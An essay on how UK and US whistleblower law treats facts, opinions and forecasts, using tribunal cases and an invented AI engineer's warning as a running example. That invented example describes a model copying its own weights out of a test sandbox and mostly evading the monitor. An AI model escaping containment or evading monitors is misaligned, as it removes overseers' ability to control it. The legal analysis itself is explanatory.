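# Facts, opinions and predictions in whistleblower law, and what they mean for warnings about AI

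## What whistleblower laws mean by a disclosure of information

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for reporting wrongdoing or danger. The US Congress added such a protection for federal civil servants to the government's personnel laws in 1978. The UK Parliament passed the Public Interest Disclosure Act, which covers private companies as well as public bodies, in 1998. Both laws protect only a particular kind of report, a *protected disclosure*, which they define as a disclosure of "information". Judges have worked out what that word means mostly in disputes over hospitals, schools, insurance claims and policing. Its meaning matters for artificial intelligence because much of what AI employees want to warn about has not happened yet.

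### Four kinds of statement

Suppose that an engineer at an AI company sends a manager this message. The example is invented.

> In last week's tests the model copied its own weights out of the sandbox in 4 of 50 runs, and our monitor flagged only one of them. The monitor is not good enough to contain this model. If we release the model in March, a copy will probably escape from a customer's network within a year. Releasing it then is reckless.

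(Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; a sandbox is a closed environment for testing it.)

The message opens with an observed fact. It could be false if the engineer miscounted, but anyone with access to the logs can check it.

The conclusion about the monitor is a *technical opinion*, which is an expert's inference about how things are, based on evidence. The evidence here is that the monitor flagged one of the four escapes. A colleague could accept that count and still disagree with the conclusion, perhaps because the test gave the model tools that no customer would give it.

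The sentence about March is a *forecast*, a statement about what will or may happen. It would still be a forecast if the engineer had written "60%" instead of "probably". Nobody can confirm it from logs in February, and if a year passed after the release without the predicted event, that would not prove "probably" was wrong.

"Reckless" is a *value judgment*. Two engineers might agree on the runs, the monitor and the odds and still disagree about whether the release is worth the risk, because the answer depends on their values as well as the evidence.

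The opinion, the forecast and the value judgment all rest on the same *factual basis*, the fifty runs and the monitor's record. People rarely separate these kinds of statement so clearly in real warnings. "This model is unsafe" contains both an opinion about how often something fails and a judgment about how much failure people should accept, and the speaker may not have distinguished the two.

### Information, a link, and a listed wrong

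The 1998 Act added the British definition to the Employment Rights Act 1996 as section 43B. The American definition for federal employees is in title 5 of the US Code, section 2302(b)(8). Both definitions have the same three parts.

| Part | UK, section 43B(1) | US, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8)(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | "any disclosure of information" | "any disclosure of information" |
| Link | which, in the worker's "reasonable belief", "tends to show" | which the employee "reasonably believes evidences" |
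| Listed wrong or danger | a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, danger to someone's health or safety, sexual harassment, environmental damage, or deliberate concealment of any of these | a breach of any law or regulation, gross mismanagement, flagrant waste of public money, misuse of official power, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" |

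The *Employment Rights Act 2025* added sexual harassment to the British list on April 6, 2026, according to the UK government's factsheet on the Act. British workers must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, a condition Parliament added in 2013.

Neither statute defines "information", limits it to facts, or requires the listed wrongs to have already happened. The British entry on health and safety covers anyone whose health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", and the other British entries also cover past, present and likely future wrongs. The American list does not specify timing, but it includes dangers, which can exist before anyone is hurt.

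These laws therefore have room for forecasts of harm, but it can be unclear whether a forecast is the information disclosed or the danger that the information must show. In the engineer's message, the test results are plainly information, and the escaped copy is the danger they are supposed to show. On that reading, the forecast is a conclusion drawn from the facts. If the engineer had sent only the forecast, it would have to serve as both the information and the thing the information shows, and most of the disputed cases are about whether it can. The technical opinion may be part of the reasoning from the tests to the danger, or it may itself be informative because of who holds it. "Reckless" fits least well, because it counts only if it corresponds to something on the list, such as gross mismanagement or a breach of a legal duty.

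The link is fairly loose. In *Whistling to no avail*, the English barristers Jeremy Lewis and John Bowers (2018) note that the Court of Appeal stressed that the British phrase is "tends to show", not "shows". This wording allows for the fact that workers often see only part of the evidence.

The two laws differ most in whom they cover. The British Act extends to workers in private firms, including many agency staff, and applies whether the wrongdoing takes place in the United Kingdom or abroad. The American statute protects employees of federal agencies and government corporations, and applicants for those jobs, but excludes the FBI, the CIA and several other intelligence bodies. It does not protect staff of private AI companies, who have to rely on other laws, a few of them written with AI developers in mind. The federal cases are useful to them only for reasoning that another court might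 adopt.

### Reasonable belief

An employee who is wrong can still be protected. Under the British test, which the Court of Appeal set out in *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017), the worker must actually believe that the information tends to show one of the listed matters, and that belief must be reasonable. The same court had earlier called belief "plainly subjective" and reasonableness an objective test in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). The employee in that case had reported what he took to be criminal incitement to religious hatred. No such offence existed at the time, but his disclosure still qualified because he reasonably believed that one did.

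The claimant in *Chesterton*, Mohamed Nurmohamed, ran the Mayfair office of a London estate agency. He told his superiors that someone was manipulating the internal accounts to hold down the commission of about a hundred senior managers, and he put the misstated costs at £2 million to £3 million. The employment tribunal found that he believed this and had reason to, but made no finding that he was right. Lord Justice Underhill, discussing the public interest condition, said that any review of reasonableness must allow for more than one reasonable view, and that a tribunal must not substitute its own view for the worker's. If judges treat technical opinions the same way, a tribunal hearing the AI engineer's case would have to decide whether someone in the engineer's position could reasonably think the monitor inadequate, without having to decide how good it was.

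A person's grounds for a belief can become inadequate over time, though. Olivier Argence-Lafon was a senior underwriter at a firm that managed insurance syndicates at Lloyd's of London. The Italian oil company ENI had made a claim for an underground blowout at a well in Vietnam, with potential costs of about $53.6 million. In November 2019, after seeing ENI's slides, Argence-Lafon told his managers that the claim was probably not valid. He thought that ENI had been vague and that the more likely cause was a loss of circulation, which the policy would not cover. He had an engineering degree but was not a drilling engineer. According to the Employment Appeal Tribunal's judgment in *O Argence-Lafon v Ark Syndicate Management Limited* (2025), the employment tribunal held that this was a protected disclosure. It noted that he had said "probably", and that he did not know enough to say "definitely".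 It also counted in his favor that his managers had encouraged him to pursue the point.

The loss adjusters then spent months answering his questions and brought in an engineer from Houston. A second firm reviewed their work, and all of them thought a blowout was likely. In September 2020 he replied that he was "convinced this is not a valid claim". The tribunal held that this message was not protected because three drilling experts had by then disagreed with him, and he could no longer reasonably believe that the claim was fraudulent or that paying it would be unlawful. The Employment Appeal Tribunal found no legal error in that decision.

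Argence-Lafon became more certain of his opinion as the evidence turned against it. An AI engineer's first warning is therefore more likely to be protected than the same warning repeated with more certainty after an expert review has rejected it. Argence-Lafon objected that the loss adjusters were not fully independent of the insurers, but the appeal judges replied that adjusters who favoured the insurers would have advised them not to pay. An AI company could not give that answer if its own staff had reviewed a model it wanted to sell. Argence-Lafon's early disclosures did not win him his whistleblowing claim, because the tribunal found that they were not the reason for his dismissal.

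British law sets stricter conditions for disclosures to anyone other than the employer. A worker who tells the employer needs only the reasonable belief already described. If the worker tells an official regulator, they must also reasonably believe that the information, "and any allegation contained in it, are substantially true". Disclosures to the press or the public carry further conditions, including that making the disclosure is reasonable in all the circumstances. The "substantially true" test fits a report of dirty wards better than a forecast, because a forecast may be well founded and never come true.

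Congress wrote the American test for reasonable belief into the statute. A belief is reasonable if a "disinterested observer", someone with no stake in the dispute, "could reasonably conclude" that the government's actions evidence a violation, one of the other listed abuses, or a danger. The observer is assumed to know the "essential facts known to and readily ascertainable by the employee". Because the test says "could", a belief can be reasonable even if other observers would conclude the opposite. Because it includes "readily ascertainable" facts, employees cannot strengthen their case by ignoring a report they could easily have read. The provision does not specify whether the observer has the employee's training. This may matter a good deal for technical opinions, since a specialist may see a pattern in test results that a layperson would take for noise.

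Motive matters little in either country. In the United States, a disclosure does not lose protection because of the employee's motive. Britain stopped requiring good faith for protection in 2013, and bad faith now only allows a tribunal to cut compensation by up to a quarter.

### Why the law requires information, and what the requirement costs

British discrimination law protects people who make allegations more broadly than whistleblower law does. An employee who alleges a breach of the Equality Act 2010 is protected against victimization unless the allegation is both false and made in bad faith. Lewis and Bowers explain the stricter rule for whistleblowers by an additional aim of the 1998 Act, which was to get the matter to someone able to look into it. Lord Borrie, who sponsored the bill in the House of Lords, said its central clause would help to ensure that those responsible for a problem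 learn of it "and can investigate it". To investigate, a manager needs somewhere to start. A manager who is told about "4 of 50 runs" knows which logs to pull, but wouldn't know what to look at if told only that something was "reckless".

The requirement also leaves employers free to make contested decisions. In the American statute, a "disclosure" does not include a communication about policy decisions that "lawfully exercise discretionary authority", unless the employee reasonably believes that the communication is evidence of a violation, one of the other listed abuses, or a substantial and specific danger. For example, a federal inspector might think that the agency should visit chemical plants every month instead of every quarter. The agency is entitled to set the schedule, and a memo that only calls it unwise expresses a *policy disagreement*. If the memo also reports three leaks that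 began and worsened between visits, the inspector can argue that the schedule itself is dangerous. So even when a communication is about a policy decision, a court still has to consider what a reasonable person could take the information in it to show.

British judges reach a similar result by different reasoning. In a case that Lewis and Bowers discuss, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that when a worker relies on a breach of legal obligation, it is not enough to believe the conduct was wrong, because conduct may be "immoral, undesirable or in breach of guidance" and still be lawful. The public interest condition serves to exclude private workplace grievances.

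However, a warning is most useful before the harm occurs, when there is still time to act on it. At that stage, there are only facts about the present and inferences from them. A law that required more would mainly protect reports that came too late. Richard Shepherd, the MP who introduced the 1998 bill, hoped that it would make it safe for employees to "sound the alarm when they come across malpractice". But even he was describing malpractice that already exists, and someone predicting harm cannot always point to any.

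Lewis and Bowers give the example of a nurse who tells hospital managers that a named doctor is putting patients at risk. Worried about confidentiality, the nurse gives no details, asks for an urgent meeting, and asks not to work alongside the doctor until then. In their preferred view, the managers have learned that a nurse who works with this doctor believes patients are in danger, strongly enough to ask for a different shift. A narrower view would treat the nurse's words as only an allegation and a request about the rota, and the hospital could punish the nurse for both. Lewis and Bowers would require less detail in a first warning than in a complaint made after the meeting, when the nurse has had the chance to explain.

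The objection is that the word "information" would then exclude almost nothing, since nearly any sincere sentence, including "this release is reckless", conveys that the speaker believes it. Lewis and Bowers largely accept this consequence and rely on the requirement of reasonable belief to limit which statements qualify. A tribunal would decide whether the speaker really held the opinion, whether there were good grounds for it, and whether the fact that this person held it tended to show a listed danger. An experienced engineer's bare forecast might then qualify even if the same forecast from a newcomer would not. The English courts agree with Lewis and Bowers only in part, accepting that an opinion may count but requiring the disclosure to have some factual content of its own.

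## Britain: when an allegation or opinion contains information

From 2009 to 2018, British tribunals took their main guidance on the word "information" from a case about a dispute between the directors of an insurance broker, Cavendish Munro. Mr Geduld was an employee and one of three directors, each of whom held 26.6% of the shares, according to Brightmine's case report, *Cavendish Munro Professional Risks Management Ltd v Geduld*. The other two removed him as a director and wanted to buy him out. His solicitors wrote to them proposing a settlement, complaining in general terms of unfair treatment and threatening legal action. The firm dismissed him at once. He had worked there for less than a year, as the headnote in *Cavendish Munro Professional Risks Management Ltd v Geduld (Rev 1)* records, which was too short a time to claim ordinary unfair dismissal, so his case depended on the letter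 being a protected disclosure.

An employment tribunal decided that it was, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, reversed the decision in August 2009. Lawyers usually date the case to 2010, when the law reports published it. Mrs Justice Slade reasoned that giving information ordinarily means "conveying facts". In her example, a hospital worker who says "The wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" is giving information, while one who says "you are not complying with Health and Safety requirements" is only making an allegation. She called Geduld's letter a "statement of position", comparable to an employee's threat to resign unless the employer treats them better.

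Slade relied partly on the rule for reports to regulators, which mentions the information "and any allegation contained in it". Parliament had used both "information" and "allegation", so she took them to mean different things. The barrister Martin Fodder, in *Whistleblowing*, doubts that this follows, because if an allegation can be "contained in" information, the same sentence can be both.

The letter did contain some facts. Lewis and Bowers point out that the solicitors had mentioned a backdated shareholders' agreement. The other directors presumably knew about it, but the Act treats drawing someone's attention to what they already know as a disclosure. Engineers at an AI company depend on this rule whenever they report test results that the company already holds. Slade held that the letter did not even draw the directors' attention to information they already had. The setting probably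 explains this result better than her definition does, since the solicitors were bargaining for a client in a dispute that both sides already understood, and nobody was raising an alarm.

### "Disgusting"

Eight months later the Employment Appeal Tribunal applied Slade's distinction to an opinion, in *Goode v Marks & Spencer Plc* (2010). Goode had worked for Marks & Spencer for almost 25 years when it proposed to cut redundancy pay from two and a half times the statutory amount for each year of service to twice that amount, and to lower the maximum from 70 weeks' pay to 52. He told his line manager that the proposals were "disgusting" and asked for the manager's opinion of them. He later emailed *The Times*, and the company dismissed him for doing so.

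The judges held that Goode's remark to his manager was at most information about "his state of mind". They also held that the claim failed even if the remark was read together with the company's written proposal, which both men knew about. The redundancy scheme was discretionary and the company was consulting staff representatives about changing it, so nobody could reasonably think the remark and the proposal showed a likely breach of a legal obligation. Goode therefore lost more because the facts behind his remark did not suggest anything unlawful than because he had expressed a value judgment. An engineer who calls a release "reckless" just after going through alarming test results with a manager would be in a stronger position, since those results could point to a danger.

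The judges sorted the email to *The Times* into information and opinion. The information was that the company had announced the proposals, wanted them to take effect on September 1, and would consult elected representatives. The opinions were that compulsory redundancies would probably follow, that the representatives were unlikely to resist the changes, and that many people would leave with smaller payments. All three opinions were forecasts, and one turned out partly wrong, because the representatives negotiated an increase in the maximum, to 62 weeks.

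The decision did not depend on this apparent ruling that forecasts are not information. The judges also found that nothing in the email, including the opinions, suggested a breach of the law, because employers can lawfully make people redundant on worse discretionary terms.

Goode's vague complaint to his manager also weakened his claim to protection for going to the newspaper. One way for a worker to qualify for protection when going to the press is to have already told the employer "substantially the same information". Goode had told his manager only that he was disgusted, so he could not qualify that way. An AI engineer who told a manager only that a release was reckless, and then gave a journalist the test results, would have the same problem.

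### A lawyer's advice

Geduld's solicitors wrote that he had been advised he was very likely to win in court, and this did not count as information. Legal advice did count in *Royal Cornwall Hospitals NHS Trust v Watkinson* (2011), an Employment Appeal Tribunal case. John Watkinson was chief executive of the trust that ran the hospital in Truro, where surgeons treated about 25 patients a year for a rare group of cancers. The regional health authority wanted to move this surgery to Plymouth, where a single team would see more cases. Many people in Cornwall objected, and the health bodies disagreed about whether they had to consult the public first.

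The trust asked a barrister, who advised that both the trust and the local body that paid for the service would act unlawfully if they moved the service without consultation. Watkinson presented this advice to a confidential session of the board on August 5, 2008. The trust suspended him that autumn and dismissed him the following April. An employment tribunal found that the trust had acted under pressure from the health authority because of what he had told the board, and awarded him £1.2 million, according to the BBC's *Appeal go-ahead on John Watkinson sacking* (2010).

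On appeal, the trust argued that Watkinson had only told the board of its duty to take part in a consultation, which was not a report of any actual or likely breach. It also argued, citing *Geduld*, that he had not disclosed information. The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected both arguments, holding that Watkinson was "giving information about what had to be done" to comply with the law. The barrister's advice did not predict whether the trust would comply, but the board knew how strongly the health authority opposed consultation. The authority's chief executive had told a meeting that the "whole of Cornwall can sign petition but won't change outcome". Given that opposition, Watkinson could reasonably believe that the advice tended to show a likely breach.

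On a narrow reading of the decision, the information was the fact that a barrister had given this advice, which anyone could check by looking at the document. On a broad reading, it was the advice itself, an expert's conclusion about what the law required. The tribunal's words fit the broad reading better, and a barrister's view of a statute is an opinion, as is an engineer's view that a monitor is inadequate. However, Watkinson was passing on an outside expert's written advice, which the board could read for itself. An employee who offers only their own conclusion gives the employer less to examine. Lewis and Bowers take the broad view and note that the appeal tribunal followed *Watkinson* in a later case about a sales manager's forecast in percentages.

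Slade herself later accepted a warning of danger as information. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal case *Norbrook Laboratories (GB) Ltd v Shaw* (2014), a worker had warned about sales representatives having to drive in heavy snow. According to XpertHR's *Whistleblowing*, Slade held that this went beyond assertion or opinion. The worker had sent three emails to two people, and Slade agreed that the emails could together be a protected disclosure, although none was one by itself. That helps employees who report a problem in several messages as they discover it.

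### Two complaints from Wandsworth

By then some tribunals thought they had to classify every sentence as either "information" or "allegation". The Court of Appeal corrected this in *Kilraine v Wandsworth LB* (2018). Karen Kilraine ran projects to raise standards in schools for the London Borough of Wandsworth, and had complained about several colleagues over the years. In 2010 the council suspended her while it investigated whether she had made unfounded allegations. It dismissed her the next year, and the employment tribunal found that the real reason was redundancy after a cut in government funding. She also claimed that the council had mistreated her for making protected disclosures, and two of her complaints were still in dispute when the case reached the Court of Appeal.

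In a letter of December 2009, Kilraine wrote that "there have been numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me, including repeated sidelining", and that she had documented them all. In an email of June 2010, she wrote that her line manager "did not support me" when she reported a concern about children's safety at a school. She said the manager replied, "I can't comment, I am never there during the school day". The employment tribunal struck out both parts of the claim before hearing any witnesses, partly because, in its view, she had made allegations and had not disclosed information.

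Mr Justice Langstaff, who heard the first appeal, thought this was the wrong question. He said the Act does not require a choice between the two, and in practice "very often information and allegation are intertwined". If a statement gives information, it does not matter that it is also an allegation. But he still rejected the 2009 letter. Without the word "inappropriate", he reasoned, Kilraine had reported only numerous incidents of behaviour towards her, so she had told the council nothing specific. Even with the word included, he added, the sentence was "far too vague" to point to a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or anything else on the statutory list.

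Deleting the judgmental word quickly shows whether a sentence has any other content. In the AI engineer's message, "Releasing it then is reckless" has no content left without "reckless", while the sentence about the fifty test runs stays intact because it contains no judgmental word. The method works less well on technical opinions. Deleting "not good enough" from "The monitor is not good enough to contain this model" leaves nothing useful, yet those words may be the considered finding of the person who tested the monitor. The method also removed too little from Kilraine's letter to settle the matter. It left "repeated sidelining", and Fodder argues that Kilraine had directed the council to the details by mentioning her own records.

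Lord Justice Sales, giving the Court of Appeal's judgment, agreed with Langstaff that information and allegations overlap. Even the sentence about dirty wards becomes an allegation if the hospital disputes it. He thought Slade had meant only that a bare accusation of breaking health and safety rules was too general, and that her wording had misled tribunals.

He then set out the test that tribunals now use. They must read "information" together with the words that follow it in the Act, "which tends to show". A statement therefore needs "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of tending to show one of the listed wrongs or dangers. There is no fixed minimum, so the tribunal must judge each statement in the light of all the facts, including the setting in which the worker made it. In Sales's version of the hospital example, a worker takes a manager to a ward, points to needles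 left lying around and accuses the hospital of breaking the health and safety rules. The accusation is too vague by itself, but it qualifies here because the worker is pointing at the evidence.

By the same reasoning, an engineer who says "this monitor isn't good enough" while showing a manager the test results has probably disclosed information. But the worker has to explain that context in the claim form and in evidence, so that the employer can dispute it. Kilraine's barrister argued that her letter was part of a long series of complaints, but he never identified which of them supplied the missing facts. The court upheld Langstaff's decision that the letter was too vague.

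The email of June 2010 had enough factual content, because Kilraine had reported what her manager said at a particular meeting. It failed instead because she had not shown that she had any legal obligation in mind when she wrote it. At the hearing her barrister suggested a duty in her contract, which the tribunal called "a very recent thought". On appeal she relied instead on laws that require councils to "make arrangements" to protect children. Sales replied that one unhelpful answer from one manager did not suggest that the council had failed to make such arrangements.

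An employee who fears that an AI model will hurt people may avoid this difficulty by relying on the entry for danger to health or safety, which does not require a breach of any law. An employee who predicts financial losses or political manipulation has no such entry and will usually have to identify a crime or a legal duty.

### Is the belief test enough?

Lewis and Bowers accept that Kilraine's 2009 letter did not qualify for protection, but they object to the finding that it contained no information. In their view, she had at least told the council that she believed there had been numerous incidents, that she had been sidelined, and that named people had tolerated bullying. They would have called this general information, too weak to support a reasonable belief that it tended to show a breach. The Act already requires such a belief, so they see no need to exclude weak reports a second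 time by reading "information" narrowly.

Lewis and Bowers draw a comparison with the law of misrepresentation, which deals with false statements that lead people into contracts. That law distinguishes facts from opinions, but a person who states an opinion may also be representing, as a fact, that they hold it, and sometimes that they have reasonable grounds for it. This argument is close to a South African view that an opinion is itself a fact.

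Sales's best answer is in the wording of the Act. The worker must reasonably believe that *the information disclosed* tends to show a danger, so having good reasons to think there is one is not enough. Suppose that the AI engineer has studied all fifty test runs but writes only "this model is unsafe". The engineer's belief may be well founded, but the engineer has passed on none of the evidence. Lewis and Bowers could reply that the engineer has still disclosed that the person who ran the tests thinks the model is unsafe. That is useful to a manager who knows who ran the tests, and it is not very different from pointing at needles on a ward. The court's allowance for context therefore already covers many of the cases that worry the critics. It is less certain to cover an expert's opinion supported only by the speaker's expertise. Here Lewis and Bowers have the better argument, because a sensible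 employer would act on such a warning.

Even when both approaches lead to the same result, the choice between them can affect how early a claim ends. A judge can decide that a letter contains no facts just by reading it, but a tribunal usually needs to hear what the worker knew before deciding whether a belief was reasonable. Reading "information" narrowly therefore makes it easier to dismiss a claim before anyone has given evidence. Early dismissal is still possible under the belief test. The tribunal struck out Kilraine's email partly because nothing in her papers suggested that she had a legal duty in mind.

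Lewis and Bowers criticize that part of the decision as well. In *Chesterton*, the case about the estate agency's accounts, the Court of Appeal had allowed workers to justify their belief that a disclosure was in the public interest with reasons they had not thought of at the time. By the same reasoning, a worker who believed that the employer was breaking the law should be able to rely later on a legal duty they had not identified. Nobody argued this point in *Kilraine*, so Lewis and Bowers consider it still open.

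On one point they are stricter than the court. Sales suggested that if a worker sincerely believes that a sufficiently specific statement tends to show a listed wrong, the belief will probably be reasonable. They reply that someone can state detailed facts while knowing they are false, or give an opinion without a good reason to hold it. They are right that a tribunal has to check the grounds separately, because an engineer who reports "4 of 50 runs" may have miscounted, and a precise forecast may be a guess.

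### What the worker believed

In *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's* (2026), the Employment Appeal Tribunal reviewed the decision of a tribunal that had accepted that Bibescu disclosed information but had neglected her belief about it. Bibescu worked for an accountancy practice whose owner had asked a contractor, Richard Grimes, to review her work because of her mistakes. She looked Grimes up in the public register of companies and found that he was disqualified from being a company director but was still listed as a director of a company associated with his wife. She also found that he was not a member of a professional body for accountants. She reported this on June 8, 2020, and the practice dismissed her three days later.

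The employment tribunal accepted that Bibescu had disclosed information, even though some of it was already public. But it held that she had acted in her own interest, and it did not find that anyone had committed a crime, breached a legal obligation or deliberately concealed anything. In February 2026, Lord Fairley, the president of the appeal tribunal, held that both conclusions rested on errors of law. The employment tribunal had considered her motive without finding out whether she believed that the disclosure was in the public interest. It had also asked whether the suspected wrongs had been proved, when it should have asked whether she believed that her information tended to show them and, if so, whether that belief was reasonable for someone in her position.

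Her victory was partial, because the appeal left in place the finding that the practice had dismissed her for poor performance and her inability to work with Grimes. Lord Fairley ordered a new tribunal to hear, almost six years after the events, her separate claim that the practice had mistreated her for making the disclosure. For that claim she needs to show only that the disclosure more than trivially influenced how the practice treated her.

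The barrister Grace Nicholls (2026), in *EAT reviews "state of mind" element of s43B*, calls the judgment a helpful summary of questions that tribunals often face. The judgment did not change the law, but it matters a good deal for predictions. A tribunal that required proof of the wrong would reject almost every forecast, because the predicted event has not happened when the worker speaks. The reference to the worker's position also means that a tribunal should judge a specialist's belief by what a specialist could reasonably conclude. This may help an engineer who sees a danger that a layperson would miss, but it may also count against one who ignores an obvious flaw in a test.

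*Bibescu* leaves the *Kilraine* test in place, so as of 2026 a British worker's disclosure must contain enough facts, and the worker must have a genuine, reasonable belief. If the AI engineer had sent "Releasing it then is reckless" without the test results, a company that punished the engineer could still argue that the message was too vague to qualify. It could not defeat the claim just by showing that no copy of the model ever escaped.

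## A forecast given as a percentage

In July 2010 a sales director at Western Union, the money transfer company, said there was a 30% chance of reaching a publicly announced sales target. He later claimed that the company had punished him for saying so. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's judgment on the company's appeal, *Western Union Payment Services Ltd v Anastasiou* (2014), is the clearest British decision on a numerical forecast.

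### 30% or 70%

New European rules were about to let shops as well as banks handle money transfers. Western Union set up a team to recruit shops as agents, and Mr Anastasiou was one of its senior members. On February 3, 2010, the chief executive, Christina Gold, told analysts from Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and other firms that the company expected to have 10,000 more agent locations running by the end of the year. On April 27, the chief operating officer told analysts that progress was good and that slightly fewer than 1,000 locations were active. The company still needed more than 9,000 others in eight months.

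The team's head, A. J. Hanna, said he had been telling senior managers since February that the target might be unrealistic. When the company proposed in June to move him to a job in the United States, he complained that it wanted to sideline him for raising this. The company asked David Fallek to investigate, and Fallek interviewed Anastasiou by telephone on July 15. Both men took notes.

Fallek wrote that Anastasiou saw "only a 70% chance" of success. The company argued that this supported its executives, since 70% is more likely than not. Anastasiou's note gave the chance as 70% if the company outsourced its sales and 30% if it kept its current sales force. The employment tribunal thought both notes honest but accepted Anastasiou's version, finding that Fallek had recorded only the first half of the answer. Anastasiou's version fitted Hanna's concerns, and Fallek's own note recorded him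 saying just beforehand that the team would have missed the goal for lack of testing, training and local resources. Leaving out the second half made a warning look like reassurance, so anyone who gives a forecast at work should write down what each figure depends on.

The tribunal then restated the forecast as a fact about the past. It said Anastasiou had disclosed that when the executives spoke to the analysts "it was in fact unlikely" that the company would reach the target, and that 700 shops in the McColl convenience store chain, which Gold had mentioned as a recent success, should not count towards it. The suspected wrong was therefore that the executives had misled investors in February and April. Whether Western Union went on to open 10,000 locations by December 31 would not by itself have shown whether they had, since they could have been overconfident in the spring even if the company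 later reached the target.

This reasoning is weak in one place, because an estimate made in mid-July does not show what the odds were in early February, when the team had twice as long to find shops. The tribunal could still reasonably use the July estimate to judge the February odds, since poor training and thin local resources had probably held the team back from the start and Hanna said he had been objecting since February. But the appeal judges did not discuss the point. An AI employee who thinks a company's past safety claim was wrong would do better to say what the evidence showed at the time.

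On appeal, Western Union argued that Anastasiou had only given a personal opinion on business strategy. Anastasiou's barrister, Martin Fodder, the critic of *Geduld* mentioned earlier, replied that reporting an opinion gives information about that opinion. In February 2014 Judge Eady and two lay members decided for Anastasiou on a narrower ground. They said they were following *Geduld*, though they thought the line between information and a statement of position "a fine one". Fallek had asked partly for opinions, but he had also asked about "the actual sales position", and Anastasiou had answered from his knowledge of the business. The ruling therefore protects an estimate with a factual basis but gives little help to someone who offers a number without one.

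Anastasiou had not named any law that the executives might have broken. The judges did not mind, because everyone in the interview understood that a company has a duty to describe its prospects to investors as accurately as possible.

### Who knew about the estimate

The employment tribunal found that Western Union had punished Anastasiou in four ways. A manager had sidelined him on three client accounts, and the company had investigated his expenses, referred the results to a disciplinary hearing, and intervened in a bankruptcy petition that he and his wife had filed in the United States. The tribunal disbelieved several of the managers' explanations and inferred that he had been punished for what he told Fallek.

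The Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned these findings. The disclosure had to have influenced the treatment more than trivially, but the employment tribunal had not found that any of the managers responsible knew what Anastasiou had said, and Fallek's report had gone to very few people. Disbelieving a manager's explanation does not show that the manager knew about the interview. The employment tribunal had itself rejected his claims over his dismissal, after accepting that the manager who dismissed him had no previous involvement in the matter. On the bankruptcy petition, it had reasoned only that the company would not have discovered the petition without the expenses investigation, which does not show why the company intervened.

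Later decisions have kept this requirement in most cases. In *Mr T Nicol v World Travel and Tourism Council and Others* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a decision-maker must know at least some of the detail of what the worker disclosed to someone else. In 2019, the Supreme Court made an exception for dismissals. According to a 2024 appeal judgment published by the National Archives, a dismissal is unfair if a superior wants the employee out for whistleblowing and hides this behind an invented reason, which an unsuspecting decision-maker then adopts. Keeping safety reports confidential may protect an AI company's staff from retaliation, but it also makes retaliation harder to prove.

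### How probable is "likely"?

Anastasiou's estimate concerned something executives had already done. A worker who warns of a future breach of the law must reasonably believe that the information tends to show a breach is "likely". The Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled on how probable a breach must be to count as "likely" in *Kraus v Penna Plc and Another*, a November 2003 judgment that lawyers usually date to 2004.

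Penna engaged Kraus, a human resources consultant, to help its client Syltone with a reorganization and redundancies. Kraus told one of Syltone's directors that the redundancies could breach employment law and expose the company to claims of unfair dismissal. Syltone soon let him go. The solicitor Martin Edwards reports in *Public interest disclosures* that the company blamed Kraus's appearance, demeanor and lack of enthusiasm for the project. An employment tribunal struck out Kraus's claim, and he lost his appeal.

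The appeal judges held that Kraus had believed only in "the possibility or the risk" of a breach, depending on what Syltone eventually did. They held that "likely" meant more probable than not, and that "may" was not a fair paraphrase of it. Under this rule, an employee who thinks there is a 55% chance of a breach can qualify for protection, while one who thinks the chance is 45% cannot. This makes early warnings harder to protect. Kraus's advice was useful because Syltone could still carry out the redundancies lawfully, but for the same reason Kraus could not call a breach probable. The rule also gives employees a reason to claim more confidence than they have.

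In 2007 the Court of Appeal criticized *Kraus* in *Babula v Waltham Forest College*, the case about the lecturer who reported an offence that did not exist. It mainly rejected a separate ruling in *Kraus*, that a worker could not rely on a legal duty that the employer did not really have, although it thought that Kraus had rightly lost on his facts. The trade magazine Personnel Today, in *Whistleblower's 'reasonable belief' is sufficient* (2007), read the criticism more broadly, as meaning that tribunals should no longer follow *Kraus*. The Court of Appeal also held that the word "likely" does not imply "that the whistle-blower must be right". The worker's prediction therefore need not be correct, but this holding does not settle how probable the worker must think the breach is.

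In *Anastasiou*, seven years after *Babula*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal again quoted the "more probable than not" reading, taking it from a 2006 case that had quoted *Kraus*. The reading did not affect the outcome, because the suspected wrong was in the past. It therefore probably still stands, but no higher court has clearly supported it.

The words "tends to show" soften the requirement that a breach be likely. Lord Justice Wall said in *Babula*, in a passage quoted in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Twist DX Ltd and Others v Dr Niall Armes* (2020), that the worker needs at least a reasonable belief that the information "tends to show" that an offence is likely. The court in *Babula* also quoted another judge, who had said that information can be "potentially powerful and material evidence" of a likely breach even if other factors would ultimately show that no breach was likely. So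 a worker who sees only some of the evidence does not have to rule out every reason why the breach might not happen. Kraus could not use this argument because he did not think his information pointed to a probable breach.

A higher court could also choose a different threshold for "likely". English judges have read the word as "may well" in a court rule about obtaining documents. Another part of the 1996 Act uses it in the test for whether a dismissed whistleblower gets temporary relief before the full hearing. There it has a special meaning, different from a better than even chance, and the employment tribunal in *Mrs G Wilson v Diageo Scotland Limited* called it a "(possibly unhelpful) term of art".

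### What has to be likely

The threshold matters less if the employee forecasts danger rather than injury. The Act's entry on the environment covers cases where the environment is likely to be "damaged", but its entry on health and safety covers cases where someone's health or safety is likely to be "endangered", which can happen without anyone being hurt.

Suppose a warehouse company is considering an AI system to drive its forklifts. An engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that the company will install it and, if it does, a 10% chance that a forklift will hit a worker in the first year.

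| Forecast | Probability | More probable than not? |
|---|---|---|
| A truck hits a worker in the first year | 80% × 10% = 8% | No |
| The company exposes its workers to a 10% risk of an accident | 80% | Yes |

Once the company has installed the system, the second forecast becomes a statement about the present. If a 10% risk counts as a danger, the workers *are being* endangered, and the engineer no longer needs the word "likely". But if the chance of installation were only 40%, neither forecast would pass the test in *Kraus*.

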